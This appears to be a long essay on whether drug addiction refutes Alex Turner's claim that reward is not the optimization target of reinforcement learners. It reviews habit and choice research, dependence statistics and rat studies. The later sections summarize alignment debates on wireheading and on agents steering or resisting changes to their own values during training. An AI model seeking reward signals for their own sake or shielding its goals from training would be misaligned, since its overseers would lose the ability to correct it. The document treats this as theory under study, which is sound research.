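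Only three of the eleven tests in Hogarth's table devalued a drug, and all three involved young adult smokers. The tests on people who were dependent on cocaine or alcohol, or who were in treatment, devalued snacks, drinks, pictures or shocks instead. The table therefore contains no direct test of whether people with severe cocaine or alcohol addiction seek the drug out of habit.

Four direct tests in rats support habit theory well. The same rats worked for both a drug and food, and devaluation reduced their food seeking but not their drug seeking. But when the lever started delivering the devalued drug again, the rats immediately sought it less. Rats also rarely form habits when they have two levers for different rewards. Hogarth argues that such fragile habits can't explain much of drug users' behaviour, because users usually get the drug they seek and have other things they could do.

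Persistence despite punishment is also consistent with both habit and planning. A rat that accepts shocks for cocaine may be acting regardless of the shocks, or it may want cocaine enough to endure them. Hogarth found 15 studies that measured both persistence and how much the animals valued the drug. In 11 of them, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more, as shown, for example, by working harder for it when there were no shocks.

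### Rats that solved puzzles for cocaine

Most rats in addiction research press the same lever thousands of times, which tends to produce a habit. People who have to find money for drugs and then a dealer, by contrast, must improvise. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, designed an experiment to imitate this improvisation. One of the team was Terry Robinson, whose theory puts "wanting" rather than habit at the centre of addiction.

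The rats faced a new puzzle every day for four weeks, using a wheel, a lever and a hole they could poke their noses into. One puzzle required exactly four lever presses followed by two turns of the wheel. If a rat pressed the lever a fifth time or poked its nose into the hole, it had to start over. Rats that solved the puzzle got five minutes with a different lever that delivered cocaine. Rats that hadn't solved it after 10 or 15 minutes got access to the cocaine lever anyway, to keep drug exposure similar across rats.

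The puzzles never became routine. Even late in a session, fewer than half of the rats' responses were correct. Yet over the four weeks the rats sought cocaine more vigorously, took more of it and worked harder to get it.

The researchers then singled out the five rats, out of 15, that scored in the top third on at least two of three measures: effort for cocaine, tolerance of shocks, and persistence when no cocaine came. These five had tolerated about the same level of shock as the others before the puzzles, but they tolerated more afterwards.

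Blocking dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens made rats work less at the puzzles, but blocking it in the outer dorsal striatum, the region thought to control habits, did not. A low dose of the blocker in that region even made them work more.

Singer and colleagues conclude that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without habitual drug seeking. However, they never devalued the cocaine. They ran their devaluation test on 12 other rats, which solved puzzles for sugar pellets and worked less when they were full. The design of the task makes a fixed routine very unlikely, because a rat has to start over on most attempts, but this is an inference rather than a measurement.

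Lüscher and colleagues object that the rats were shocked when they took cocaine, not while they worked on the puzzles. They accept that taking a drug may stay goal-directed, but their claim is about seeking it, and nobody had tested whether rats would keep solving puzzles when the puzzles themselves brought shocks. They also think the odd effect of the low dose shows that the outer dorsal striatum was involved after all.

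The objection protects habit theory by narrowing what it covers. If rats can come to accept shocks for cocaine while seeking it flexibly, then much of what people mean by addiction doesn't require habitual seeking.

### What habit theorists still claim

Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, narrows the theory further, writing that drug use need not always be habitual and that most habits never become compulsions. Someone who always uses drugs in the same place may do so from habit, but may plan when an unexpected opportunity comes up. Weak control by the prefrontal cortex could make either kind of behaviour hard to control. She also doubts that the model-free score in the two-stage task measures habits. If it doesn't, the task is poor evidence for either side.

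These concessions make the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, since almost any mixture of habits and plans now fits it. The word "compulsive" is also disputed. George, Ahmed and Gilpin (2022), in *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?*, point out that the main diagnostic manuals do not explicitly use it for addiction, although Ersche thinks one of them describes the same thing in other words.

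In *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) take a middle position. They think drug use can become a habit in certain circumstances, such as under stress, while the person's general ability to pursue goals stays intact, and they regard habit and planning as two ends of a scale. Giannone and colleagues reached a similar view after a meta-analysis of animal experiments with alcohol. They added that studies have not found strong correlations between how habitual an animal's behavior is and how compulsive it is. If compulsion grew out of habit, one would expect the most habitual animals to be the most compulsive.

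### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with rats suggest that the same drug history can produce both habitual and goal-directed behaviour. In *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum* (May 2026), 32 male rats had the same training with a seeking lever and a taking lever for cocaine. On a later devaluation test, 17 scored as goal-directed, 12 as habitual and 3 as in between. The cut-offs were close, at 70% and 80%, so some rats in different classes may have behaved much alike.

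The human tests have mainly raised doubts about the devaluation method. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) trained 107 students for either one day or three days to press keys for money, then made one of the outcomes cost them money. Earlier experiments had devalued snacks by feeding people until they were full, but a full person may still want a snack for later and deliberately press for it.

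When the outcome was money, most students stopped responding for the bad outcome, and three days of training made them no more habitual than one day did. Students who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the snack experiments and again found that people looked habitual when the devaluation had not worked well on them.

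This supports Hogarth's view, because some of the "habits" in the literature may be misunderstandings. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (January 2026) also supports it. In that study, people who knew which action earned which outcome were more likely to behave in a goal-directed way. Knowing which action went with which stimulus made no clear difference.

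But Vázquez-Millán and colleagues still think people have habits, which they can override when they have time to reflect. They cite experiments in which habits showed up when participants had to respond very fast. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from Hogarth's eight negative tests. Drug users might suppress a habit in a quiet laboratory but act on it in the street, where cues are stronger and they are paying less attention.

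In *Left Ventral Caudate Functional Connectivity* (2025), Fisher‐Fox, Dzemidzic and colleagues did link people's drinking to habitual responding in a task like Ersche's. They suggest that changes in one part of the striatum partly explain the link. They too call for more research on how the task relates to drinking outside the laboratory.

### Using drugs for relief

If addicted people have a plan, they may be seeking relief more than pleasure. The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit applied their opponent-process theory to smoking in 1973. They proposed that the brain responds to a drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant reaction that brings mood back down. With repeated use, the reaction gets stronger and lasts longer.

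Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first dose lifts someone's mood from 0 to 10. After months of use, their mood between doses has sunk to −8, and a dose lifts it only to 2. The drug now barely feels good, but it still improves their mood by 10 points. They have as much reason to take the drug as they did at first, and a new reason to dread being without it.

Learning theorists call this negative reinforcement: an action becomes more likely because it ends something unpleasant. Lüscher and colleagues write that withdrawal from alcohol or opioids involves stress messengers in and around the amygdala, and that a messenger called dynorphin may add to the low mood. They suggest that these changes may contribute to compulsion, but they don't equate them with it.

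Relief from distress could train a habit or motivate a plan. In one theory, distress comes to trigger drug use automatically after the drug has relieved it many times. Hogarth thinks instead that distress raises the value people expect from the drug. He cites evidence that rats sought heroin more as soon as they went into withdrawal, even though pressing the lever gave them none. This looks like a change in expected value, but if the rats had previously taken heroin during withdrawal, withdrawal could also have triggered a habit.

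About 30 studies found that a tendency to drink or take drugs in response to bad feelings accounts for part of the link between addiction and problems such as depression, anxiety or childhood abuse. This supports the idea that people use drugs to cope, but most of the studies measured everything at once, so they can't show what caused what. Many other studies found that people with more severe alcohol dependence respond no more strongly to a bad mood than lighter drinkers do. Relief from bad feelings probably explains some people's drug use much better than others'.

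Planned drug use is a bigger problem for Turner's argument than habitual use, because someone who plans to take a drug is pursuing something. Smokers chose tobacco less after using the nicotine spray, which gave them nicotine without a cigarette. Unless the spray simply put them off smoking, they had wanted cigarettes at least partly for nicotine's effects on them. Wanting those effects is closer to reward-seeking than wanting the cigarette itself.

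How close drug use comes to seeking reward depends on what "reward" means. If reward is how a person feels, then someone who drinks to stop feeling lonely is seeking reward without the task, since the drink changes the feeling but brings no company. If reward is the dopamine teaching signal, the same drinker is not seeking reward, since they would presumably have no use for a burst of dopamine that left them feeling just as lonely.

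## Why do most people who try drugs not become addicted?

Turner's prediction is about what usually happens when an agent is trained on reward, so the strength of the counterexample depends partly on how often drug use leads to addiction.

### How many users become dependent

Large US surveys count people who meet the criteria for "substance dependence", the American Psychiatric Association's former term for addiction. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) uses one of these surveys to estimate how likely users of a drug are to become dependent on it at some point. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (Cougle, Hakes and colleagues, 2016) uses the same survey to study people who took a drug weekly or daily. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the first paper and the last two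 from the second.

| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life | Weekly users dependent in the past year | Daily users dependent in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 49.9% | no figure |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 17.0% | 18.8% |

Nicotine is the exception, since about two thirds of users eventually become dependent. It takes about 27 years for half of these cases to appear, which may partly explain why only about 32% of tobacco users had become dependent in an older survey of people aged 15 to 54, described in *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use*. But people can be dependent on a drug without pursuing it above almost everything else. Many dependent smokers keep their jobs and families, which fits Turner's expectation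 that people will have weaker, secondary values around reward.

Estimates for heroin are rougher because general surveys include few heroin users. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try it become addicted. Rivera, Havens and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of Heroin Dependence in Newly Incident Heroin Users*, pooled three US surveys and found that 26% of people who had ever used heroin had been dependent on it. But according to Michigan State University's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018), about 30% of new users in the researchers' own data became dependent within a year, and in some years the share was nearly 50 to 60%.

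A lifetime rate can't really be lower than a first-year rate. The difference could be due to chance, but James Anthony, the study's senior author, points out that heroin users who die or go to prison aren't counted. Lifetime rates for heroin are therefore probably too low.

### Too little exposure, or something better to do

People can avoid addiction for two quite different reasons. Someone who tried cocaine twice at parties has given credit assignment very little to work with, so their lack of interest in it doesn't test Turner's claim. Someone who used cocaine heavily and still cared more about their family had every opportunity to become a reward-seeker and didn't. Only people like this are evidence for the claim. (Others refuse the first dose to protect what they value, which is a separate argument.)

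The figures for regular users help separate the two reasons. About half of weekly cocaine users were dependent, though the survey included only 58 of them, compared with a fifth of everyone who ever uses it. Light use may therefore explain much of cocaine's low overall rate of dependence. For alcohol and cannabis, more than 80% of daily users were not dependent. Some regular users become dependent later, however. A third of the weekly smokers who were not dependent at the first interview had become dependent by the second, about three years later.

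Regular use also depends partly on how much someone likes the drug. People who tried cocaine and found that other things mattered more never became weekly users, so the 50% figure leaves out the people who best fit Turner's account. And a daily drinker may have just one glass of wine with dinner, so daily drinking is a weak test.

When a doctor prescribes a drug, how much the patient takes depends less on whether they like it. Robinson and Berridge report that fewer than 4% of people who receive opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, report that fewer than 10% of Parkinson's patients come to overuse their dopamine medication, although they take it for years. These rates are low despite real exposure, but tablets act more slowly than injected or smoked drugs.

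Cantin and colleagues also discuss American soldiers who used heroin regularly in Vietnam, some of whom became physically dependent. About 90% stopped when they came home. They had used enough heroin to learn from it. But heroin had been cheap and easy to get in Vietnam, and there was little else to do. Going home changed both the supply and the alternatives, so we can't tell how far the soldiers stopped because of their other values and how far because heroin was harder to find.

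### How long dependence lasts

Many people who do become dependent later stop. In *Addiction and Choice*, the psychologist Gene Heyman uses national survey data and finds that a roughly constant share of the people who are still dependent quit each year. For cannabis, *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* cites a review's estimate of about one in six. At that rate, about half would have stopped after four years and 84% after ten.

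A constant rate of quitting does not fit easily with Redish's 2004 model, in which a drug's value rises with every use, so quitting should get harder every year. Even without that effect, the rate should fall because the people who find it easiest to quit leave the group first. Perhaps people have more reason to quit as they get older, which would offset the expected fall.

Some people recover from alcohol dependence without giving up alcohol. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* looked at US adults who had been dependent more than a year earlier. Only 25% were still dependent. About 18% now abstained, and nearly 30% drank without symptoms.

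Doctors and researchers who work in clinics get a bleaker impression, partly because people with long addictions are overrepresented among their patients. Suppose that 100 people become addicted every year, 80 of them for one year and 20 for twenty years. At any moment there are 80 short-term cases and 400 long-term ones. If everyone were equally likely to seek treatment, 83% of the patients in a clinic would be long-term cases, even though only 20% of addictions last that long.

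Surveys have the opposite bias, because they include only survivors. *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort* followed 312 men with alcohol problems between 1947 and 1997. Only 21% recovered, and 160 died during the study. The true recovery rate for alcohol probably lies between the two results, though the studies also differ in period and country.

### Rats with something else to choose

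Researchers can control drug exposure much better in rats than in people. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007), rats chose eight times a day between an infusion of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats sampled both rewards every day before choosing. They favoured saccharin from the second day, and 94% ended up preferring it.

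The researchers then tried to make the rats prefer cocaine. They raised the dose sixfold, to just below the level that causes convulsions, and in another test made the rats wait up to 18 seconds for the saccharin. Neither change reversed the preference. Eleven other rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, and more than tripled their intake. These rats also soon came to prefer saccharin.

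Cantin and colleagues, from the same laboratory, reviewed five years of these experiments. Only 16 of 184 rats (9%) preferred cocaine, and even among the heaviest past users, fewer than 15% did. In one test, rats chose sweet water and cocaine equally often only when the water took about eight times as many lever presses.

These results are surprising because rats work so hard for cocaine when they have no alternative. In one experiment, rats were willing to make twice as many presses for cocaine as for sweet water when researchers offered each separately, but they chose sweet water when they could have either. Cocaine makes rats more active, which inflates the number of presses. When the researchers added ten-minute gaps to let this effect wear off, other rats worked about equally hard for both.

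Social contact can compete with drugs too. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). Rats that scored high on measures of addiction also chose company, though less often when it came after a delay or with a punishment.

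The choice also affected later craving. Rats that had methamphetamine taken away by the researchers pressed for it more after 15 days than after one day. Rats that had given it up for company showed no such increase.

Alcohol gave the opposite result in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022), where 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. Rats that had lived alone for weeks, and worked harder for company as a result, still chose alcohol almost every time. Yet the same laboratory had found that only about 15% of rats choose alcohol over saccharin. Many of the Geneva mice also preferred cocaine to fat when the dose was high. Whether animals prefer drugs to other things therefore depends on the drug, the dose and the alternative.

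It is also unclear how much a preference for saccharin helps Turner. Saccharin is sweet but provides no nourishment, so a rat that drinks it is arguably getting reward without the task. If reward means pleasure, the rats may have picked the larger reward. (They also chose real sugar over cocaine, but sugar tastes sweet too, so that doesn't settle the matter.) The results help Turner more if reward means dopamine, because most rats passed up cocaine even though it releases an unusually large amount of dopamine and continues to do so with repeated use.

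### Paying people to stay abstinent

In a treatment called contingency management, addicted people receive vouchers, prizes or paid work if they stay off drugs. The philosopher Hanna Pickard regards its success as particularly striking evidence that addicted people can respond to incentives, and writes in *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease* that employment has been the most successful reward so far.

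If a voucher can outweigh a drug, the drug has limited value to that person, and they are not helpless against their desire for it. But addicted people may still need a larger incentive than others. Cantin and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people dependent on cocaine chose it over money more often than long-term users who were not dependent, whatever amount was offered.

Heyman, Pickard and others conclude that addiction involves choice. They think addicted people weigh the drawbacks of using drugs and the alternatives, though perhaps badly. The main opposing view has been that addiction is a brain disease that makes drug use compulsive. Pickard firmly rejects the claim that drug use is compulsive, if that means people cannot stop, but she doesn't know whether addiction is a brain disease and suspects it is in some cases. Markus Heilig and other defenders of the disease view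 now largely agree with her that addicted people have some freedom to choose, but they hold that the disease badly damages their ability to choose well.

Pickard argues that to show addiction is a disease in this sense, researchers would have to show that something in the brain has gone wrong and that this causes the pattern of drug use. A difference in the brain isn't enough, because all learning changes the brain. She illustrates how a healthy brain could also produce harmful behavior with a gosling that imprints on a fox and follows it until the fox eats it. The gosling's brain may be working exactly as it should, in a situation that evolution did not prepare it for. Perhaps addiction is similar, a normal response to drugs that are purer and easier to get than anything our ancestors encountered.

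This dispute affects what addiction can show about reinforcement learning. If drugs damage the brain, an addicted person is poor evidence about how healthy learners turn out. The counterexample is more relevant if addiction is normal learning in an unusual environment, because then a healthy learner can come to seek drugs.

### Preferences that don't last

The psychiatrist George Ainslie goes further than the choice theorists in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024). He argues that reward drives addictions in the same way as it drives any other choice, and that addictions differ only in their time course, because the addicted person prefers the drug temporarily.

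One explanation for temporary preferences is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value rises steeply as it gets close. Suppose a drink on Friday night is worth 5 to someone and a clear head on Saturday is worth 9, and the person divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A week before, the drink counts for 5/8, or about 0.6, and the clear head for 9/9, or 1, so the person plans to stay sober. On Friday night the drink counts for 5 and the clear head for only 4.5, so the person drinks. If the person discounted by a fixed percentage per day instead, the preference would never reverse.

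Ainslie mentions a second explanation, that a drug or a strong emotion can briefly make a reward more powerful and people fail to anticipate this. This is close to Robinson and Berridge's account, in which "wanting" surges when a cue appears. But Ainslie thinks that if someone preferred the drug no matter how far away in time it was, we could not distinguish it from a normal goal, except perhaps by its eventual harm to evolutionary fitness.

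On this view, a person who gives up cocaine for their children is following reward just as much as one who doesn't. Low rates of addiction would then be evidence of which rewards people usually follow, not of whether people seek reward. Turner can accept much of this, since he agrees that reward shapes what people pursue. That doesn't mean they pursue those things for the sake of reward, and Ainslie's argument about time course doesn't show that they do.

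### The vulnerable minority

Robinson and Berridge reply differently to the evidence that most users stay in control or quit. They never claimed that drugs sensitize everyone. Many of the people who quit in their 30s or 40s may never have become strongly sensitized, and an average over all users hides the few who did. The rats that preferred cocaine resemble those few. Three of them kept choosing it even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. A minority of animals also keep taking drugs that come with shocks.

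Explaining addiction by vulnerability is circular if "vulnerable" just means "became addicted". Researchers need to identify vulnerable people before they become addicted, and so far they can do so only roughly. In the survey that Cougle and colleagues used, weekly drinkers with a depressive disorder had 40% higher odds of later becoming dependent on alcohol, a difference far too small to predict who will.

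Even if the minority is real, it shows only that reinforcement can produce a drug-seeker, which Turner doesn't deny. The rats are the best evidence that other values usually outweigh the drug after heavy exposure, since they had taken a lot of cocaine and could have had more.

Most people who try drugs may avoid addiction only because the drugs aren't rewarding enough. Most of the mice in the Geneva experiments came to prefer dopamine stimulation to fat once the stimulation was strong enough, though a risk of shock deterred most of them. The low rate of addiction to existing drugs is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a stronger reward signal that carried no penalty.

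## How do shard theorists explain addiction, and do their replies work?

Most people who try drugs don't become addicted, but the counterexample depends on those who do. Alex Turner explains what they pursue using shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope published in September 2022. The theory treats a person's values as a collection of learned influences on decisions. Each influence, called a shard, is active in certain contexts and was formed by a set of similar past rewards.

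### From juice to wanting juice

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who sees a pouch of juice, reaches for it and drinks. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the juice. *Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts how the baby eventually learns to move around looking for the pouch and to work out where it might be.

By then the baby has a juice-shard, which favours plans that end in juice. The thoughts that reward strengthened were about juice, so Pope and Turner conclude that the baby wants juice and not the activation of its reward circuit. They acknowledge in a footnote that people can also form shards aimed at pleasure.

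When several shards are active, each makes a given plan more or less likely, which Pope and Turner describe as bidding. One commenter compared this to the brain of the lamprey, a fish in which separate brain regions each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, and the striatum lets the strongest bid through. The comparison makes it more plausible that brains choose by bidding, but it doesn't show that reward creates the shards.

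The theory also assumes that people learn most of their values during their own lifetimes. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that genes specify the cortex's starting structure but put little information about behaviour into it. He believes that most of our thinking comes from learning to predict upcoming sensory input, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then steers it.

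*Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. In the juice example, if a baby can draw the broader lesson that sweet things feel good, a sip of juice could teach it something closer to a taste for pleasure than a taste for juice.

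### A strong shard for cocaine

Turner applied the theory to cocaine in a later essay about value drift, which he defines as a substantial shift in the relative influence of the shards active in everyday situations. Cocaine produces a huge reward, so credit assignment strongly reinforces the decision to take it. The user develops an unusually strong cocaine-shard that is active in an unusually wide range of situations. On this account, the user comes to want cocaine much as the baby came to want juice, and neither wants reward as such.

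Turner admits that this is a simplification. Taken literally, it predicts more addiction than actually occurs. If a huge reward quickly built a dominant shard, most people who tried cocaine would soon become dependent. Most never do, and even rats with a history of heavy cocaine use usually chose saccharin over cocaine. A shard that grew a little with each dose, like the drug's value in Redish's model, would fit these results better, and shard theory allows for that.

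The essay's conclusion raises a different problem, because Turner writes there that trying cocaine strengthens decision-making "which uses cocaine and which pursues rewarding activities". If cocaine makes someone keener on rewarding activities in general, it has moved them somewhat towards seeking reward, which is part of what the objection claims. Turner may mean only the activities that went with the cocaine, such as going to parties, but he doesn't say so, and the broader reading is more natural.

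The same essay suggests how people might talk themselves into things they would reject if they saw them plainly. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She wants to please him, which gives her a motive to convert, but she would reject that plan because of her other values if she considered it openly. Instead, she thinks of harmless reasons to go to Rick's church: it's respectful, it's interesting, and she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. Going to church then brings its own rewards, and she converts. Someone who has quit cocaine could return to it the same way, by deciding to go to a party just to see old friends.

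A commenter objected that all of Alice's shards use the same model of the world, so if one can foresee her conversion, the others can too. Turner called this an important uncertainty and suggested that some planning is subconscious, so not every shard can see it. He may be right, but shard theory could then explain almost any relapse by assuming a hidden plan.

### The fake lollipop and the kidnapper

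Turner argues that someone whose reward circuitry is wired to an electrode will usually, but not necessarily, come to want the electrode. Credit assignment has no direct access to the outside world, so it can strengthen only what the brain was representing when the reward came.

He imagines captors who blindfold you and convince you that you are about to taste a lollipop. They fake its smell and texture and use electricity to stimulate your taste buds exactly as a lollipop would. When they release you, you haven't learned to value electricity on your tongue, because your brain never represented the electricity.

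In another of Turner's examples, a villain ties you to a chair and stimulates your reward circuitry to turn you into an addict. If you could pretend convincingly enough that you were saving a puppy's life, the stimulation would strengthen your altruism instead. Turner doubts that people can fool their own brains this well, but he has tried a milder version. When a friend compliments his writing, he concentrates on the careful thinking that went into it, hoping to reinforce that thinking rather than a desire for approval. He has a hunch that this works, but no evidence.

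Animal experiments support the main point. Olds's rats presumably knew nothing about electrodes, and they returned to the place on the floor where they had been stimulated. When other researchers paired stimulation of the amygdala with sugar, cocaine or an electrified rod, many rats pursued whichever one had been paired with the stimulation.

The cocaine users who favoured a button that gave doses too weak to feel are a harder case, because their brains must have tracked the buttons unconsciously. The brain can therefore represent things a person isn't consciously thinking about, so a prisoner who thought hard about puppies might still come to like the villain's chair.

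The argument also helps Turner much less with drugs than with hidden electrodes, because drug users know what they have taken and usually took it for its effects. Turner treats the diner who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be as an exception, but people about to smoke cocaine surely do normally think about the high. The high follows within seconds, so credit assignment strengthens that thought. Thoughts about the dealer and the pipe share the credit, but by Turner's own account of how people come to care about reward, drugs should lead people to care about it more reliably than pizza does.

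### Refusing the first dose

A reward can't shape someone who never receives it. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that a reinforcement learner that explored everything would eventually drop an anvil on its head, and would also take every addictive drug many times and become addicted. A sensible designer would therefore let the learner use foresight to decide what to explore, so that it could avoid cocaine as well as the anvil.

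This works because people judge a plan by the values they have now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone values family life at 10 and cocaine, which they have never tried, at 0. They expect addiction would leave them a fifth of their family life. By their present values, a future with cocaine is worth 2 and a future without it is worth 10, so they refuse. After months of use they might value cocaine at 20, and a future with it would then be worth 22 to them, against 10 without it. Byrnes agrees that drugs and wireheading trap those who try them, but he doesn't think anyone gets hooked just by understanding how a drug works.

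Jacob Cannell, another commenter, objected that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward, and should seek it. He accepted that people often avoid drugs roughly as Turner describes, but thought they do so because pleasure is only part of what they want. Turner replied that long before people knew about reward circuitry, they noticed that giving in to a vice makes giving in again more likely.

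Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that we can learn much about agents trained on reward from the fact that people don't pursue it. He thinks the brain does a great deal besides reinforcement learning, and that our fear of death and our hopes for our children don't look like products of reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that any reinforcement learner's code has other parts too, and that the brain's built-in rewards still have an outsized effect on what people pursue. But he would soften Turner's claim to say only that reinforcement learners won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

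If Christiano's doubt is right and most human motives come from something other than reinforcement, then how people respond to heroin is poor evidence for or against Turner's claim, whether they refuse it or can't give it up.

Christiano also questioned whether limited exploration could make an agent value its task instead of reward. He thought this would require reward to match the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied that a strong match in the first few examples might be enough. The learner could then come to want the task, the reward or both. If it wanted the task and became clever enough, it could avoid situations where reward doesn't match the task, just as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs.

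Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward differs from the task only in drastic situations. But if the two differ slightly everywhere, he argued, a learner that thinks about reward will do slightly better almost every time. Byrnes agreed that this favours reward-seeking, other things being equal, but said that other features of the learning algorithm could outweigh it.

Heroin is easy to recognize and refuse, but people face small gaps of this kind at every meal, when they choose between what nourishes them and what tastes best. One commenter proposed delicious food as a better example of human wireheading than drugs, because it is legal, socially acceptable and everywhere. Turner thought this was a good but weak point, because most people don't make their lives mainly about food. His reply is fair, since his essay predicts that interest in pleasure will be widespread but secondary.

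Byrnes's argument explains why many people refuse drugs, but people protect only some of their values. Pope gives the example of a pill that improves your skill in the programming language JavaScript until it exceeds your skill in Python. You would probably take it, but you wouldn't take a pill that made you a worse person. Someone who thinks acquiring a taste for wine is a similarly harmless change has no reason to refuse the first glass.

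Refusing heroin also doesn't show what a person is protecting. Someone who cared only about lifelong pleasure would refuse it too if they expected it to make them miserable. To distinguish this person from a devoted parent, we would have to offer both of them a drug that gave lasting bliss and good health but left them indifferent to their children. The pleasure-seeker would accept it and the parent would refuse.

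Turner advises keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand the consequences of addiction. The advice is sensible, but it implies that a learner without foresight might well become addicted, and it doesn't address what such a learner would then want.

### Ketamine before mathematics

Peli Grietzer, who also writes about shard theory, describes a kind of protection that doesn't require foresight. In his example, a man studies mathematics every evening and cares a lot about doing it well. One evening someone gives him ketamine, a drug he knows little about, and he takes it before studying. The studying goes terribly, but he has a good time, so credit assignment strengthens his tendency to take ketamine before studying.

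He also learns that ketamine ruins his studying. The next evening, his already strong desire to do mathematics weighs against taking the drug. After one dose, he is less likely to take ketamine before studying than he was at the start, even though reward directly strengthened that choice. This can happen because he can learn a fact from a single evening, while reinforcement builds up gradually.

The protection depends on how soon the harm becomes clear. Suppose the man's desire to study counts for 5 against the drug, and each evening's dose adds 0.5 in its favour. His desire to study outweighs the pull of the drug by 5 to 0.5 if he notices the harm after one evening, but the drug's pull is stronger by 10 to 5 if he doesn't notice until the twentieth. Cigarettes do most of their harm decades later and hardly interfere with an evening's work, which may be one reason so many users become dependent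 on nicotine, although it is also legal and easy to get. A drug that improved his studying at first would be worse still, because his love of mathematics would then count in its favour.

Grietzer proposed a test with an artificial agent that gets reward for jumping high and then encounters potions that weaken its jumps but multiply its reward. He had not yet run the experiment when a reader asked about the results.

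### Addiction as a defeat

The AI researcher Leo Gao agrees with Turner that trained agents don't have reward as their goal, but considers wireheading much more likely than Turner does. He divides a person into a learning algorithm, which is the brain's reward circuitry, and a policy, which is the rest of the brain and the part people identify with. The learning algorithm is fairly simple and can't take wireheading electrodes into account until someone gets one, at which point it rewires the rest of the brain to want to keep it. The policy can plan ahead, and it usually protects itself by keeping such rewards out of reach. On Gao's account, addiction happens when the policy fails to foresee what a drug will do and the learning algorithm changes the policy's goals.

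Gao also argues that an agent that exists in the same world as its reward mechanism has no well-defined "reward" to care about. The agent could care about a number in a computer's memory, the state of a transistor, or whether training preserves the agent itself, but each of these is a fact about the world, like the amount of trash on the floor. An agent can therefore wirehead without having reward itself as its goal.

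Gao and Turner agree that the addict ends up liking the drug more and that reward caused the change. They disagree mainly about how often the learning algorithm changes a policy that tries to avoid being changed. One reader replied to Gao that the algorithm can strengthen only behaviour that has occurred, so a clever policy can avoid the behaviour and never have it reinforced. Gao answered that a learning algorithm need not wait for the behaviour to occur. For example, reward circuitry that did a little planning of its own could steer people towards things they hadn't yet realized were addictive.

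Failing to foresee addiction explains first use better than relapse. Someone who goes back to heroin after a year without it already knows what it does. Gao could say that the learning algorithm had already changed this person's goals, but the person had also wanted to quit and had stayed off heroin for that year. Ainslie's temporary preferences, or a surge of "wanting" at the sight of a cue, explain the relapse without assuming that the person miscalculated.

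### What would an addict accept instead?

None of these accounts establishes what addicted people are after. One way to find out is to change part of what a drug offers and see whether they still want it. The possible targets lead to different predictions:

| What the person wants | Another drug with the same effect | A different kind of drug, equally rewarding | The usual drug with its effect blocked |
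|---|---|---|---|
| The drug itself | Refuses | Refuses | Keeps taking it |
| The drug's particular effect | Accepts | Refuses | Stops |
| Reward of any kind | Accepts | Accepts | Stops |

Real choices between drugs are harder to interpret, because people also switch in response to price, supply and withdrawal, and nobody knows how to match a dose of heroin with an equally rewarding dose of cocaine. Habit could also keep someone injecting for a while after the effect had gone. Even so, the evidence rules out the drug itself as the usual target of people who take opioids.

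### One opioid for another

Experienced users have trouble telling opioids apart. *Heroin and its metabolites* describes an experiment in which Martin and Fraser injected opioid users with heroin and morphine, in doses that relieve pain equally, without telling them which was which. The users reported similar relaxation, nausea and sleepiness from both. But they identified morphine more accurately than heroin, so the two may not feel exactly the same. Rats trained to signal when they have had heroin give the same signal for morphine, but only at a much larger dose.

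Evidence from treatment supports the same conclusion. The North American Opiate Medication Initiative (NAOMI) was a trial in Vancouver and Montreal for people who had been dependent on opioids for at least five years. *Differential long-term outcomes for voluntary and involuntary transition* reports that 115 of them received injectable heroin for a year, 111 received methadone by mouth, and 25 received injections of hydromorphone, a prescription painkiller. *Client satisfaction among participants in a randomized trial* reports that the researchers included hydromorphone so that urine tests could check what people said about using street heroin. The researchers didn't tell the people getting injections which drug they were on, and *New Approaches in Drug Dependence* notes that the participants couldn't identify it accurately.

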